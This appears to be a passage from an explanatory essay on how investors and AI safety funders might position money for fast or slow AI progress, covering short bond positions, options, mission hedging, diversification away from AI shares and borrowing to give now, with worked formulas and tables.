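The carry depends on how much the sale proceeds earned relative to inflation, because the debt on a real bond grows with prices. The table shows total profit after inflation as a share of the sale proceeds.

| Return on the sale proceeds, after borrowing fees | Total profit |
|---|---|
| One point a year above inflation | 37% |
| Equal to inflation | 33% |
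| Nothing, with inflation at 3% a year | 22% |

Short-term rates were above inflation for most of the period, so a large investor with good terms was probably near the top of the table. A small investor whose broker kept the interest would have done much worse.

The profit also fluctuated. By October 2023, when the yield averaged 2.48%, the reader was about 25% ahead before carry, but two months later the gain had shrunk to 13%. Someone who first sold short in October would have been down about 20% by September 2024. If their position had been five times their capital, they would have lost nearly all of that capital about two years before the yield passed 3%. *Some Thoughts on the 5.42% Yield at the 20-Year Treasury Auction* (Richter, 2026) reports that the twenty-year nominal yield fell by around 130 basis points in the eleven months after the same October 2023 peak.

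Real yields more than doubled over the years of the January trade while AI advanced quickly, but inflation, public borrowing and Federal Reserve policy can account for much of the rise. Asianet Newsable's *US 10-Year Treasury Yield Soars To 24-Year High* reports that Barclays thought bond markets had yet to price in the risk of sustained productivity growth, which would be one of the mildest effects of transformative AI. If Barclays was right, the short seller made money mostly for reasons unrelated to AI progress.

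### Shares and options

Critics of the trade argue that a bet on fast AI should depend more directly on AI. Demographics, climate change, wars and populist governments all affect thirty-year yields, and any of them could wipe out a short position before AI arrives, especially one that uses borrowed money. The seller who started in October 2023 is an example. These critics would rather buy companies that AI helps, such as chipmakers, and short those it will disrupt. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* also predicts that share prices will rise for AI companies and their suppliers and fall for businesses that AI can replace.

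Options limit the possible loss. *My simple AGI investment & insurance strategy*, a forum post, recommends call options that last two to three years. A call gives its owner the right to buy at a fixed price, in this case 30% or 40% above the current level of a broad share index. The post argues that such options are cheap because traders consider so large a rise very unlikely. If a call at 135 on an index now at 100 cost 2, its owner would make 63 if the index reached 200 and lose only the 2 if it stayed below 135. (These prices are illustrative.)

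A buyer of these options never faces a margin call, unlike someone who buys index futures or shorts Treasuries. The post reports that the options doubled in value within months, but acknowledges that some of this was lucky timing unrelated to AI. The main drawback is that the options expire, so an investor who expects transformative AI in the late 2030s might have to replace them five times and lose the whole premium each time. The post responds that traders may see the boom coming and bid up the options before it begins.

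Consumption smoothing, which supports shorting bonds, is also a reason to be a little less confident that a share index will jump as soon as investors come to expect AI. In the simplest formula for share prices, $P = d/(r-g)$, the price depends on next year's dividend $d$, the discount rate $r$ and dividend growth $g$. With $\gamma = 1$, impatience of 1% and no uncertainty, $r$ is always one percentage point above $g$. News of faster growth therefore raises both by the same amount and leaves the price unchanged. Shares would rise later, as dividends grew, or sooner if profits took a larger share of the economy.

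Investors have been much quicker to buy AI shares than to sell bonds because of AI, so shares and options look like a better bet on abundance than a short bond position. Shares also pay their owners while they wait, whereas a short position usually costs money to hold. The short position is more useful if investors come to fear extinction, which would hurt both shares and bonds. It could also protect an owner of AI shares if rising interest rates lower the shares' value. It would not help in an AI bust, when share prices and bond yields would probably both fall, causing both bets on fast AI to lose money.

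## Why would an AI safety funder want money in slow-AI worlds?

If bond prices already reflect the right chance of transformative AI, neither the owner nor the short seller of a long bond can expect to profit from AI. A funder of AI safety research could still have a reason to take one side. The funder cares about how much good the money does, and that may depend on whether AI progress is slow or fast.

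### Mission hedging

In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, Roth Tran (2017) asked how much a charitable foundation should invest in companies that cause the problem it works on. Foundations usually avoid such companies or ignore the conflict and invest for the best return. She suggested that some should own more of these companies than an ordinary investor would, and called this mission hedging. For example, a foundation that fights lung cancer could buy tobacco shares. The shares should rise if people smoke more, so the foundation will have more money when more smokers need help. It will be poorer if people smoke less, but will also have less to do.

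In her model, the foundation invests its endowment, a shock changes both asset prices and the amount of harm, and the foundation then spends all its money on reducing the harm. Moving a little money from asset $k$ to asset $j$ changes its expected utility by

$$a_0\,\mathrm{Cov}(U_A,\; r_j - r_k) \;+\; a_0\,\mathbb{E}[U_A]\;\mathbb{E}[r_j - r_k],$$

where $a_0$ is the endowment, $r$ is an asset's return and $U_A$ is the value of one more dollar after the shock. The second term is the usual comparison of expected returns. The first is positive if $j$ tends to beat $k$ when a dollar is worth more.

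Mission hedging therefore works only if a dollar does more good when there is more harm. Roth Tran gives two reasons why it might. Damage can accelerate, as when a species loses the last of its habitat. Or a given sum may prevent a fixed share of the harm, so an advertising campaign that persuades a certain fraction of smokers to quit helps more people when there are more smokers. (The working paper's formal conditions also make each extra dollar worth more than the last, which looks like a sign error. Taken literally, they would tell the foundation to gamble everything on one outcome.)

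A climate example from the Effective Altruism Forum shows that mission hedging can be worthwhile even if it lowers returns. A $1 million endowment earns $50,000 in a diversified portfolio. In fossil-fuel shares, it earns $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe, or $35,000 on average if both are equally likely. Each $1,000 spent on climate projects buys 10 years of healthy life under mild warming and 100 under severe warming. The fossil-fuel portfolio therefore buys 3,050 healthy years on average, and the diversified one 2,750. These numbers are made up. With the same returns, the fossil-fuel portfolio would do better only if a dollar did more than four times as much good under severe warming as under mild warming.

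Roth Tran told the American Economic Association that this was "a specific strategy for specific foundations". It would not suit a university, for example, whose broad aims are not closely tied to climate change. An AI safety funder's mission is narrow enough, but it is much less clear that a dollar does more good when AI arrives sooner.

### Mission leveraging

A dollar might instead do more good when the problem is less severe. The forum post *Mission-correlated investing* advises funders to hold more of the assets that do well when a dollar does more good, whether the world is then better or worse. When the world is then better, this is called mission leveraging, a term unrelated to borrowing. For example, strong sales of meat substitutes in rich countries may show that promoting them elsewhere would work too. A funder who wants people to eat less meat would therefore want to own shares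 in the companies that make them.

The post gives one AI example of each policy. In the first, which it credits to Jonas Vollmer, owning AI companies is mission hedging if short timelines are more dangerous and a dollar does more good in them. In the second, a fund that saves for the distant future will probably do most of its good if AI is slow, so it may want fewer AI shares than usual. If slow AI is also safer, a safety funder who buys long bonds to have more money in slow-AI worlds is mission leveraging.

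### The two-state rule

Suppose AI progress will be either slow, with probability $\pi_S$, or fast, with probability $\pi_F$, and that assets are fairly priced. Ignoring interest, a claim that pays $1 only in the slow world then costs $\pi_S$ dollars, and one that pays $1 only in the fast world costs $\pi_F$ dollars. The funder chooses how much wealth to have in each world, $W_S$ and $W_F$.

An extra dollar is worth $a_S W_S^{-\eta}$ in the slow world and $a_F W_F^{-\eta}$ in the fast one. If the funder is equally wealthy in both worlds, these values differ only through $a_S$ and $a_F$. The exponent $\eta$ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as the funder gets wealthier, as $\gamma$ did for household consumption. At $\eta = 1$, doubling the funder's wealth halves the value of the next dollar.

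To have one more dollar in the slow world, the funder must give up $\pi_S/\pi_F$ dollars in the fast one. At the best split, this trade brings no gain:

$$\pi_S\,a_S W_S^{-\eta} = \pi_F \cdot \frac{\pi_S}{\pi_F}\; a_F W_F^{-\eta}.$$

The probabilities cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{W_S}{W_F} = \left(\frac{a_S}{a_F}\right)^{1/\eta}.$$

A dollar that pays out only in the more likely world costs proportionally more, so the probabilities of the two worlds cancel out when a funder decides how to split their money between them. A funder can therefore expect fast AI and still want most of their money in the slow world.

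Take a funder with $10 million who thinks the two worlds are equally likely. In the slow world, each doubling of the money adds four percentage points to the chance that AI turns out well, and in the fast world it adds one. So $\eta$ is 1 and a dollar is worth four times as much in the slow world, which means the funder should have $16 million there and $4 million in the fast world. Compared with $10 million in each, the chance of a good outcome rises by 2.7 points in the slow world and falls by 1.3 in the fast one, an average gain of 0.7 points.

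If each doubling added four points in the fast world and one in the slow world, the funder should have $16 million in the fast world and $4 million in the slow one. The average gain would be the same as in the reverse case. But if slow AI is safer to begin with, having more money in the slow world widens the gap between the two worlds' chances of success by about four points, while having more in the fast world narrows it by the same amount. *Mission-correlated investing* counts the wider spread as a drawback of mission leveraging. This seems wrong if all that matters is whether AI turns out well, because the overall chance of success depends only on the average.

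The gain is small unless a dollar's value differs a lot between the worlds. The table assumes $\eta = 1$, even odds and $10 million to invest.

| How many times more a dollar is worth in one world | Best wealth there | Best wealth in the other world | Gain, as an equivalent increase in the funder's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $12.0m | $8.0m | 2% |
| 2 | $13.3m | $6.7m | 6% |
| 4 | $16.0m | $4.0m | 21% |
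| 10 | $18.2m | $1.8m | 47% |

These gains assume that the funder can bet directly on slow or fast AI at no cost. Even then, a funder who thinks a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much in the slow world would gain only 2%, and ordinary trading costs or a poorly matched asset could easily erase that gain.

### Disagreeing with the market

A funder might also buy slow-AI assets because they look cheap. This is ordinary profit-seeking, and someone with no interest in AI safety would have the same reason to do it. If the funder's probabilities are $q_S$ and $q_F$, and market prices imply $p_S$ and $p_F$, the rule becomes

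$$\frac{W_S}{W_F} = \left(\frac{a_S}{a_F}\times\frac{q_S/q_F}{p_S/p_F}\right)^{1/\eta}.$$

The first fraction measures the mission-related reason for wanting money in slow-AI worlds, and the second measures the funder's disagreement with the market. If the market puts the chance of fast AI at 20% and the funder puts it at 10%, the second fraction is 2.25. The funder would then want more money in the slow world even if a dollar did the same good in both.

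Safety funders often think fast AI is more likely than the market does. If a funder puts the chance at 50% and the market puts it at 20%, the funder's odds of fast AI are four times the market's. A dollar would then have to be worth more than four times as much in the slow world for this funder to want more money there than in the fast world. The case for mission leveraging is therefore weakest for people who think the market badly underestimates AI.

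### If safety is cheaper in slow worlds

It is tempting to say that money should go where it buys the most safety. But a funder who can buy a lot of safety cheaply may have less need for more of it. Suppose each dollar buys $b$ units of safety, and the value of another unit falls with the amount bought, at the rate $\eta$. An extra dollar is then worth

$$b\,(bW)^{-\eta} = b^{\,1-\eta}\,W^{-\eta},$$

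so $b^{1-\eta}$ takes the place of $a$ in the original rule:

$$\frac{W_S}{W_F} = \left(\frac{b_S}{b_F}\right)^{(1-\eta)/\eta}.$$

The table shows the result if a dollar buys four times as much safety in the slow world.

| $\eta$ | Best ratio of slow-world to fast-world wealth | Resulting ratio of safety bought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

With $\eta = 0.5$, the value of extra safety falls slowly as the funder buys more, so the funder puts most of the money in the slow world, where safety is cheaper. With $\eta = 2$, the funder wants twice as much money in the fast world, even though each dollar buys only a quarter as much safety there. A household may similarly spend more on heating when fuel is expensive, because it can't do without heat.

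With $\eta = 1$, a common assumption among donors in this debate, cheaper research in the slow world would not by itself be a reason to want more money there. The funder would also have to believe that extra research loses value fairly slowly, or that the slow world has some other advantage.

### More time to use the money

One advantage of slow AI is that a funder has time to train researchers, wait for results and stop paying for work that isn't helping. A doctorate takes about five years, so a new scholarship may achieve nothing if AI arrives in three.

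Suppose the funder can spend for $T$ years, that each year's spending does good separately, and that it has diminishing returns within the year. The best plan is to spend the same amount each year, and an extra dollar is worth

$$(W/T)^{-\eta} = T^{\eta}\,W^{-\eta}.$$

If we replace $a$ with $T^\eta$, the best ratio of slow-world to fast-world wealth is $T_S/T_F$ for any $\eta$. For example, a funder who would have twenty years in the slow world and five in the fast one should have four times as much money in the slow world.

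This probably overstates the advantage. Research in the fifteenth year may be less useful than research in the third, because others have had more time to make the same discoveries. In that case, a grant in the slow world only brings forward a result that someone would have reached anyway, whereas in the fast world there may not be time for anyone else to find it.

*We need unhobbled donors*, a LessWrong post, argues that existing donors lose little by giving too early compared with giving too late, partly because the first groups to frame a policy debate influence those that follow. If this is right, a funder can prepare for fast AI by giving more now. Any money they still hold in ten years will be useful mostly if AI has not yet arrived, so it makes sense to invest that money for slow-AI worlds.

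### More danger, but less time

The risk of catastrophe may be higher in fast-AI worlds, because companies and governments would have less time to prepare. The safety field would also be smaller and less experienced, so good projects might still lack funding. Both factors would make a dollar more valuable in those worlds, as long as the funder can spend it in time.

In a spreadsheet shared in a forum comment, Vollmer assumes that money is ten times as useful with short timelines as with long ones. In his model, AI companies return 20% a year for ten years if timelines are short, and less than the global share market if they are long. Their expected return is no higher than the market's, so the model doesn't rely on AI shares being underpriced. With $\eta = 1$, owning AI shares is as good for the funder as an extra 2% return a year.

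At that value of $\eta$, the two-state rule would give the funder ten times as much money in the fast world as in the slow one. But the tenfold difference is an assumption, and Vollmer warned that he had not thought carefully about his inputs. (Another commenter assumed lower returns because AI shares are volatile, and got a loss of 1.1% a year.)

A funder might also worry that buying AI shares would help the companies build dangerous systems faster. Roth Tran reviewed the evidence and found that share purchases change what companies do only when the investment is far larger than mission hedging would usually require.

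A more serious problem is that the money may arrive too late in fast worlds. Suppose money that arrives in time is ten times as useful in fast worlds as in slow ones. If it arrives in time in only one fast world in ten, it is on average no more useful in fast worlds than in slow ones. The climate example has a similar problem, since fossil-fuel shares could keep rising after it was too late to do much about warming.

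Money can also arrive before anyone is ready to use it well. In *The Flood*, Leicht worries that people who become rich from AI companies will find few established policy organisations to support. The donors may then give more than those organisations can use well, or not give at all. New organisations take time to build, so this is likely to be a bigger problem in fast-AI worlds.

### Where other funders' money will be

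The two-state rule is most useful if $W$ is the wealth of all safety funders combined. A grant does little good if someone else would have made it, so the value of one funder's dollar depends on how much the others have.

Much of AI safety's future funding depends on AI companies doing well. In the 2025 talk *How to spend 100x more on safety*, the head of Manifund, a platform that funds safety projects, estimates that safety spending is hundreds of millions of dollars a year and expects billions of dollars of Anthropic and OpenAI shares to become available for safety work soon. Those shares would probably be worth far more in a fast-AI world than after an AI bust.

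Suppose other funders will have $3 billion in the fast world and $1 billion in the slow one. If $\eta$ is 1 and money is equally useful in both worlds at equal funding, an extra dollar is worth three times as much in the slow world. A funder with $10 million is too small to change this, so at fair prices they should put all their savings into slow-AI assets. If money is instead ten times as useful in the fast world at equal funding, an extra dollar is worth more than three times as much there, and the small funder should put all their savings into fast-AI assets.

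A large funder whose fortune is in AI shares may already have more money in fast-AI worlds than the rule recommends, even if they believe a dollar does more good there. They could correct this by selling some of the shares, without betting on interest rates.

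## Would long bonds give a safety funder that payoff?

A safety funder who expects money to do more good if AI is slow could put some of it in long bonds. The funder could easily get the money back, because Treasuries sell quickly and any they keep pay on known dates. It is much less clear whether the bonds would gain value in slow-AI worlds, or whether that gain would be noticeable among bond price changes from other causes.

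In the earlier example, a thirty-year bond gained 25% when a 20% chance of fast AI disappeared and lost nearly all its value when fast AI became certain. Suppose a funder with $10 million agrees with the market's 20% and thinks a dollar is worth four times as much in the slow world. Under the two-state rule with $\eta = 1$, the funder puts $7.1 million in the bond and keeps the rest in cash, ending up with $11.8 million if AI is slow and $2.9 million if it is fast.

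The funder therefore bets most of the fund to have 18% more in the slow world. In another year like 2022, when a bond of this kind lost 41% after inflation, they would lose 29% of the fund even if there were no news about AI. If both the market and the funder put the chance of fast AI at 2% instead of 20%, the same calculation gives the funder only about 1.5% more in the slow world.

### The bond may gain in the wrong world

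Those figures depend on long bonds gaining when AI slows down. In the event studies, long yields tended to fall around releases that brought forecasts of advanced AI forward. If that pattern continues, owners of long bonds will do better in fast-AI worlds, and a funder who wants money in slow ones should short the bonds instead.

Whether long bonds would pay off if AI is late probably depends on how the delay happens. After a crash in AI shares and a recession, long yields would probably fall, as they did after the dotcom bubble, and the funder would gain. But AI could also add less to productivity than investors had hoped without causing a crash. Tax revenue would then fall short, and on the fiscal argument of Lustig, Kung and Paron, Treasury yields could rise, which would lose the funder money in the slow-AI scenario they were saving for.

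If yields fall in response to AI news for some years and rise only when a boom is close, whether the funder gains or loses also depends on when it sells.

### What a loose connection is worth

A two-world example can't properly describe an asset that moves mostly for other reasons. *When to diversify?*, a forum post on mission-correlated investing, offers a better method. The good an investment eventually does is its growth, $R$, multiplied by the good each dollar does when the funder spends it, $V$. If we measure $V$ relative to its average, so that its own average is 1, then

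$$\mathbb{E}[RV] = \mathbb{E}[R] + \mathrm{Cov}(R,V), \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(R,V) = \rho\,\sigma\,s.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the volatility of the investment (the standard deviation of its yearly return), $s$ is the volatility of a dollar's usefulness, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the investment's return and a dollar's usefulness. The covariance, which the post calls the mission-correlated return, adds to the expected return, so funders can compare it directly with fees, interest and ordinary profits. For a funder who thinks fast AI makes money more useful, the post estimates this return at about 1% a year on AI shares, with a correlation of 0.3.

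The funder also has to decide how much to hold. If they put a share $w$ of the fund in the bond and the rest in cash, and both $R$ and $V$ follow bell curves in logs, the position is worth the same to them as a guaranteed extra return of

$$w\mu + w\rho\sigma s - \tfrac{1}{2}\eta w^2\sigma^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the bond's expected return above cash. The last term is the cost of risk. The expression is largest when

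$$w = \frac{\mu + \rho\sigma s}{\eta\,\sigma^2}.$$

The worked allocation uses long TIPS with a duration of 20. If their yields move six basis points on a typical day, they move about 0.95 percentage points over a year, so $\sigma$ is roughly 20%. If a dollar is worth four times as much in one of two equally likely worlds, and the funder learns gradually over ten years which world it is in, $s$ is about 22% a year. The table uses 20% for both $\sigma$ and $s$, with $\eta = 1$ and $\mu = 0$.

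| Correlation of the bond with slow AI | Mission-correlated return | Best position for a $10 million fund | Benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −1.2% | Short $3 million | $18,000 |
| −0.1 | −0.4% | Short $1 million | $2,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | Own $1 million | $2,000 |
| 0.3 | 1.2% | Own $3 million | $18,000 |
| 1 (a perfect bet on slow AI) | 4.0% | Own $10 million | $200,000 |

Bond investors have many things to think about besides AI, so 0.1 seems a reasonable guess for the correlation if the sign is right. At that correlation, the funder should put $1 million in long TIPS as a bet on slow AI progress, and the benefit is $2,000 a year. Working out whether to make the investment could easily cost more than that. The benefit is so small because it rises with the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.1 gives only 1% of the benefit of a perfectly correlated bet.

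A funder who gets the sign of the correlation wrong loses three times as much as they would gain by getting it right. If they own $3 million of the bond because they believe the correlation is 0.3, and it is really −0.3, they lose the equivalent of $54,000 a year. If they are only 60% sure that it is 0.3 rather than −0.3, the average correlation is 0.06, and their best holding is $600,000, for a benefit of about $700 a year.

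The term premium, the ordinary reason to own long bonds, can easily be more important. If it is 0.7 percentage points, the estimate for ten-year Treasuries in spring 2026, the formula adds $1.75 million to the position regardless of what the funder thinks about AI.

Small donors' giving barely changes the value of the next dollar, so their risk aversion ($\eta$) should be low, which is a reason to take larger positions. *When to diversify?* accepts this in theory but recommends only somewhat lower risk aversion, since the model may be wrong and many small donors may make the same bet. A larger position also doesn't raise the mission-correlated return on each dollar. At a correlation of 0.1, trading costs of 0.4% a year would cancel that return.

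### Would an ordinary portfolio do better?

A 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum compared mission hedging with trying to earn more. It was about funders who want to have money when AI progress is fast, but the same arithmetic applies in reverse to funders who want to have it when progress is slow.

The funder in this model has half their money in an old, concentrated holding, such as shares in a company they founded, and half in a diversified portfolio. They sell a little of the old holding and can put the proceeds into assets that follow AI progress or into more of the diversified portfolio, which they enlarge with borrowed money. The model calculates which use of the next dollar does more good.

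The answer depends partly on how unpredictable AI progress is. If everyone knows how fast AI will advance, the funder has nothing to hedge. The essay measured this in several ways, none of them very close to what a funder cares about:

| Proxy for AI progress | Data | Yearly volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of American industries | 1973–2013 | 18–20% |
| Scores on AI benchmarks | 1985–2019 | 15% |
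| Metaculus dates for general AI, spread across forecasters | April 2022 | 9% |
| The same forecast as it changed over time | To April 2022 | 4% |

The other main input is the correlation between an asset and AI progress. Across American industries, revenue and share returns had a correlation of about 0.2, which fell almost to zero after subtracting the movement of the whole market. Semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with AI benchmark scores, barely more than the 0.15 for the S&P 500. The author concluded that a simple basket of AI-related shares would have a correlation of 0.3 at best, and doubted that even a carefully chosen one could exceed 0.5.

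With these inputs, the diversified portfolio was usually the better choice. If AI progress has a volatility of 20%, the hedge needs a correlation of at least 0.25 to be the better use of the next dollar. At 15% it needs 0.3, and at 10% it needs 0.5. Below 10%, no plausible correlation is enough. The author thought there was a 70% chance that safety donors should not add a mission hedge.

Borrowing accounts for most of this result. The essay assumed that a mix of global shares and bonds would return 5% a year with 9% volatility. A funder who can borrow at 2% and tolerate 30% volatility could raise that return to about 12%, while AI shares would return 7%. In the worlds where the funder wants the money, AI shares would have to beat their own average by about five percentage points a year to match the leveraged mix.

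Long bonds face the same hurdle with a lower expected return and probably a weaker correlation. The diversified portfolio already contains bonds, so a funder who follows this advice will own some even without a view on AI.

Many funders can't borrow that much or tolerate that much risk. *Asset allocation and leverage for altruists with constraints* assumes limits of this kind and aims to maximize the long-run growth of all altruistic money combined. The 2022 essay suggests that funders with strict limits on borrowing should probably mission hedge, because AI shares offer a high return without a loan. This doesn't much help the case for long bonds, which can be almost as volatile as shares but have a lower expected return.

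Borrowing to invest is dangerous too. In the essay's historical data, American shares leveraged to a volatility of 30% lost 96% between 1929 and 1932, and ten-year Treasuries leveraged to the same volatility lost 95% between 1950 and 1981.

All of these inputs date from 2022 or earlier, and some are clearly out of date. The essay assumed a borrowing cost of 2%, when a large broker was charging 1.83%. In November 2026, three-month Treasury bills alone yielded 4.26%. At a borrowing cost of 4.5%, the enlarged portfolio would return about 6% instead of 12% if its assets still earned 5%, though they probably earn more now that bond yields are higher. AI also had only a small effect on Google's share price in 2022. AI shares may well be more correlated with AI progress today, which would make them better to hold as a hedge against fast progress and better to sell as a bet on slow progress.

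The closest thing to a newer estimate for bonds is the rank correlation of 0.58 between AI forecasts and twenty-year TIPS yields around Andrews and Farboodi's release dates. This correlation is too fragile to use in the allocation formula, but its sign is wrong for a slow-AI funder, so it doesn't support assuming that bonds correlate positively with slow AI.

### Other ways to have money if AI is slow

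A patient funder already has more money in slow-AI worlds, because its money has longer to grow. At a real return of 5%, a fund grows 2.7-fold in twenty years but only 1.3-fold in five, so the funder has about twice as much in the slow world without any bet on AI. When the 2022 essay allowed for this growth, it found no plausible inputs that would justify adding AI shares as a hedge.

Keeping some grants for later is therefore itself a bet on slow AI. Suppose a funder postpones a $1 million grant for ten years and buys ten-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.78%. If they can reinvest the coupons at the same rate, they will have $1.32 million in today's purchasing power, a gain of 32%. If AI arrives first, the money may come too late to do any good. This payoff is close to that of the thirty-year bond in the first example, but the gain doesn't depend on what investors believe about AI or on the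 resale price of a bond.

A funder that buys bonds instead of making a grant now gives up whatever the grant would have achieved, which could be a lot if early work shapes what others do later. For a ten-year plan, a ten-year TIPS is also a better fit than a thirty-year one, because the funder can hold it to maturity instead of selling it at an uncertain price.

Assets can target an AI bust more directly:

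| Position | AI bust | Slow AI without a bust | Fast AI | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long bonds | Probably gain | Could gain or lose | Could gain or lose | Mostly move for other reasons |
| Short AI shares | Gain | Gain if the shares lag | Large losses | Broker can demand more collateral |
| Put options on AI shares | Large gain | Usually expire worthless | Expire worthless | The premium, paid again each year |
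| Cash | Keeps its value | Earns the short-term rate | Earns the short-term rate | No special gain from slow AI |

A put option gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price. If AI shares trade at 100 with 30% volatility and interest is 4.26%, the standard option-pricing formula gives a price of about 2.7 for a one-year put at 80. If the shares then halve, the put pays 30, or eleven times its cost. Sellers usually charge more than the formula price for protection against crashes, and a funder who buys a new put each year for five years without a crash will have spent at least 13% of the value protected.

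Short sellers avoid that yearly premium, but their losses have no limit. A funder who shorts $1 million of AI shares gains $500,000 if the shares halve in price and loses $1 million if they double. The funder would have to cover that loss during a boom, perhaps just when fast AI progress was making safety grants more urgent.

Cash doesn't gain from slow AI progress, but it would have avoided the bond losses of 2022. Holding cash may be enough for a funder who mainly wants to keep paying salaries after an AI crash.

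### Funders whose money is in AI companies

For the largest group of new safety donors, selling AI shares would be more useful than buying long bonds. *Most donors get risk wrong* (Lewars, 2026) describes a donation adviser's clients who hold nearly all their wealth in one AI company and then give it away very cautiously. In April 2026, Anthropic staff could sell some of their shares, but so many kept them that buyers could not get as many as they wanted. Semiconductor and AI hardware companies lost more than $1 trillion in value that July.

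Keeping the shares has paid off so far, as Anthropic has since been valued at $965 billion. But Lewars argues that if AI valuations crash, most of this community's funding will disappear at once, and a donated dollar will be worth the most then, but only donors who have already diversified will have money to give.

AI safety depends on a few funders. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, acknowledges that it and the foundation Good Ventures provide much of the field's philanthropic funding. If AI shares crashed, other shares would probably be falling too, so moving from AI companies into a general share fund would give only partial protection.

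*When to diversify?* estimates that if 30% of the money effective altruists plan to give is in one risky company, the mission-correlated return on its shares is about −10% a year, with a range from −24% to −2%. The shares would have to earn about ten percentage points a year more than other investments to make up for this. Per dollar, the penalty is 25 times as large as the benefit of buying a long bond with a correlation of 0.1. The post applies the estimate to anyone saving to give in a field whose major donors are heavily concentrated in one risky asset or sector, which would include AI safety. A safety funder who expects money to be most useful when AI progress is fast could offset the penalty by the 1% a year that the post estimates for AI shares.

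Concentration also slows growth by raising volatility. Long-run growth is roughly the average yearly return minus half the squared volatility. A portfolio that grows at 5% a year with a volatility of 15% would grow at 1.6% if its volatility rose to 30% and its average return stayed the same.

Suppose a donor has $8 million in AI shares and $2 million in cash, and a bust halves the shares. They lose $4 million. If they had sold $2 million of the shares beforehand and kept the proceeds in cash, they would have lost $3 million. If they had instead put the proceeds in thirty-year Treasuries, and yields had fallen 0.7 percentage points as they did in 2000, the bonds would have gained 11% and cut the loss to about $2.8 million.

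Most of the protection therefore comes from selling the shares, and choosing bonds over cash adds or subtracts much less. If yields rose by 0.7 percentage points instead, the donor with bonds would lose about $3.2 million.

Bonds and shares can fall together, as they did in 2022, when inflation and rising interest rates hurt both. The S&P 500 fell by about 19% and long bonds had one of their worst years. An AI crash could follow that pattern if high rates caused it, for example by making borrowing for data centres too expensive. It would look more like the 2000 crash if disappointing profits caused it and the Federal Reserve cut rates in response. A donor who isn't sure which to expect could split the proceeds between long bonds and cash.

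Some donors can't sell their shares in AI companies. Many employees face lock-ups and limited sale windows, and one safety donor with a stake in Anthropic wrote in a forum discussion that illiquidity was a big constraint on their giving. Puts on listed AI shares would be only a loose hedge for these donors, because a private company's value can fall while listed companies do well.

Selling AI shares also removes the worry that a funder's money helps AI companies grow, though it probably helps them only a little. The Total Portfolio Project, a research group, estimates that each extra dollar invested in an average listed American company increases the company's size by about three cents, and by less for the largest ones.

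### Borrowing to give now

A funder who expects fast AI could do the opposite and borrow at a long fixed rate to make grants today. Chow and colleagues call this "impatient philanthropy", in contrast to Phil Trammell's "patient philanthropy", the idea that donors who care equally about all future years should invest their money for a long time before giving it away. Donors who expect fast AI discount the future more than the market does, so the same reasoning favours giving early.

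Chow and colleagues advised donors to plan with their own discount rate instead of the market's, but not to rethink their whole approach. This could mean borrowing or simply saving less. A foundation with an endowment would start by saving less, since it can spend its own money faster before it needs to borrow.

Whether a funder should borrow depends on the chance that repayment won't matter because AI has left everyone either dead or extremely rich. Suppose the funder borrows for ten years at a real rate $r$, and a dollar would do as much good in ten years as it does today if neither happens. Borrowing is worthwhile if the chance of either outcome within ten years is above $1 - (1+r)^{-10}$.

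| Borrowing terms | Real rate | Chance of AI needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year government rate, end of 2022 | 1.6% | 15% |
| Ten-year government rate, November 2026 | 2.78% | 24% |
| Loan at 6%, with inflation of 2.15% | 3.8% | 31% |

Yields have risen since Chow and colleagues wrote their post, which makes the idea much less attractive, and few charities can borrow as cheaply as a government. The threshold also rises steeply if money will be more useful later. For a funder who thinks a dollar will do twice as much good in ten years if AI is slow, the threshold is a 62% chance of AI, even at the government rate of November 2026.

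A long fixed-rate debt and a long bond of the same size roughly cancel out, so a funder who wants money in slow-AI worlds should avoid such debt. Donors who borrow against AI shares risk owing the same amount after an AI bust, with much less to repay it from.

No AI safety funder appears to have published a policy of owning long bonds to have more money if AI progress is slow. According to *When to diversify?*, Open Philanthropy has mentioned considering mission-correlated strategies in general. The closest public example is an individual's bet in the opposite direction. Chow and colleagues report that AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has written that he is or was short thirty-year government bonds.
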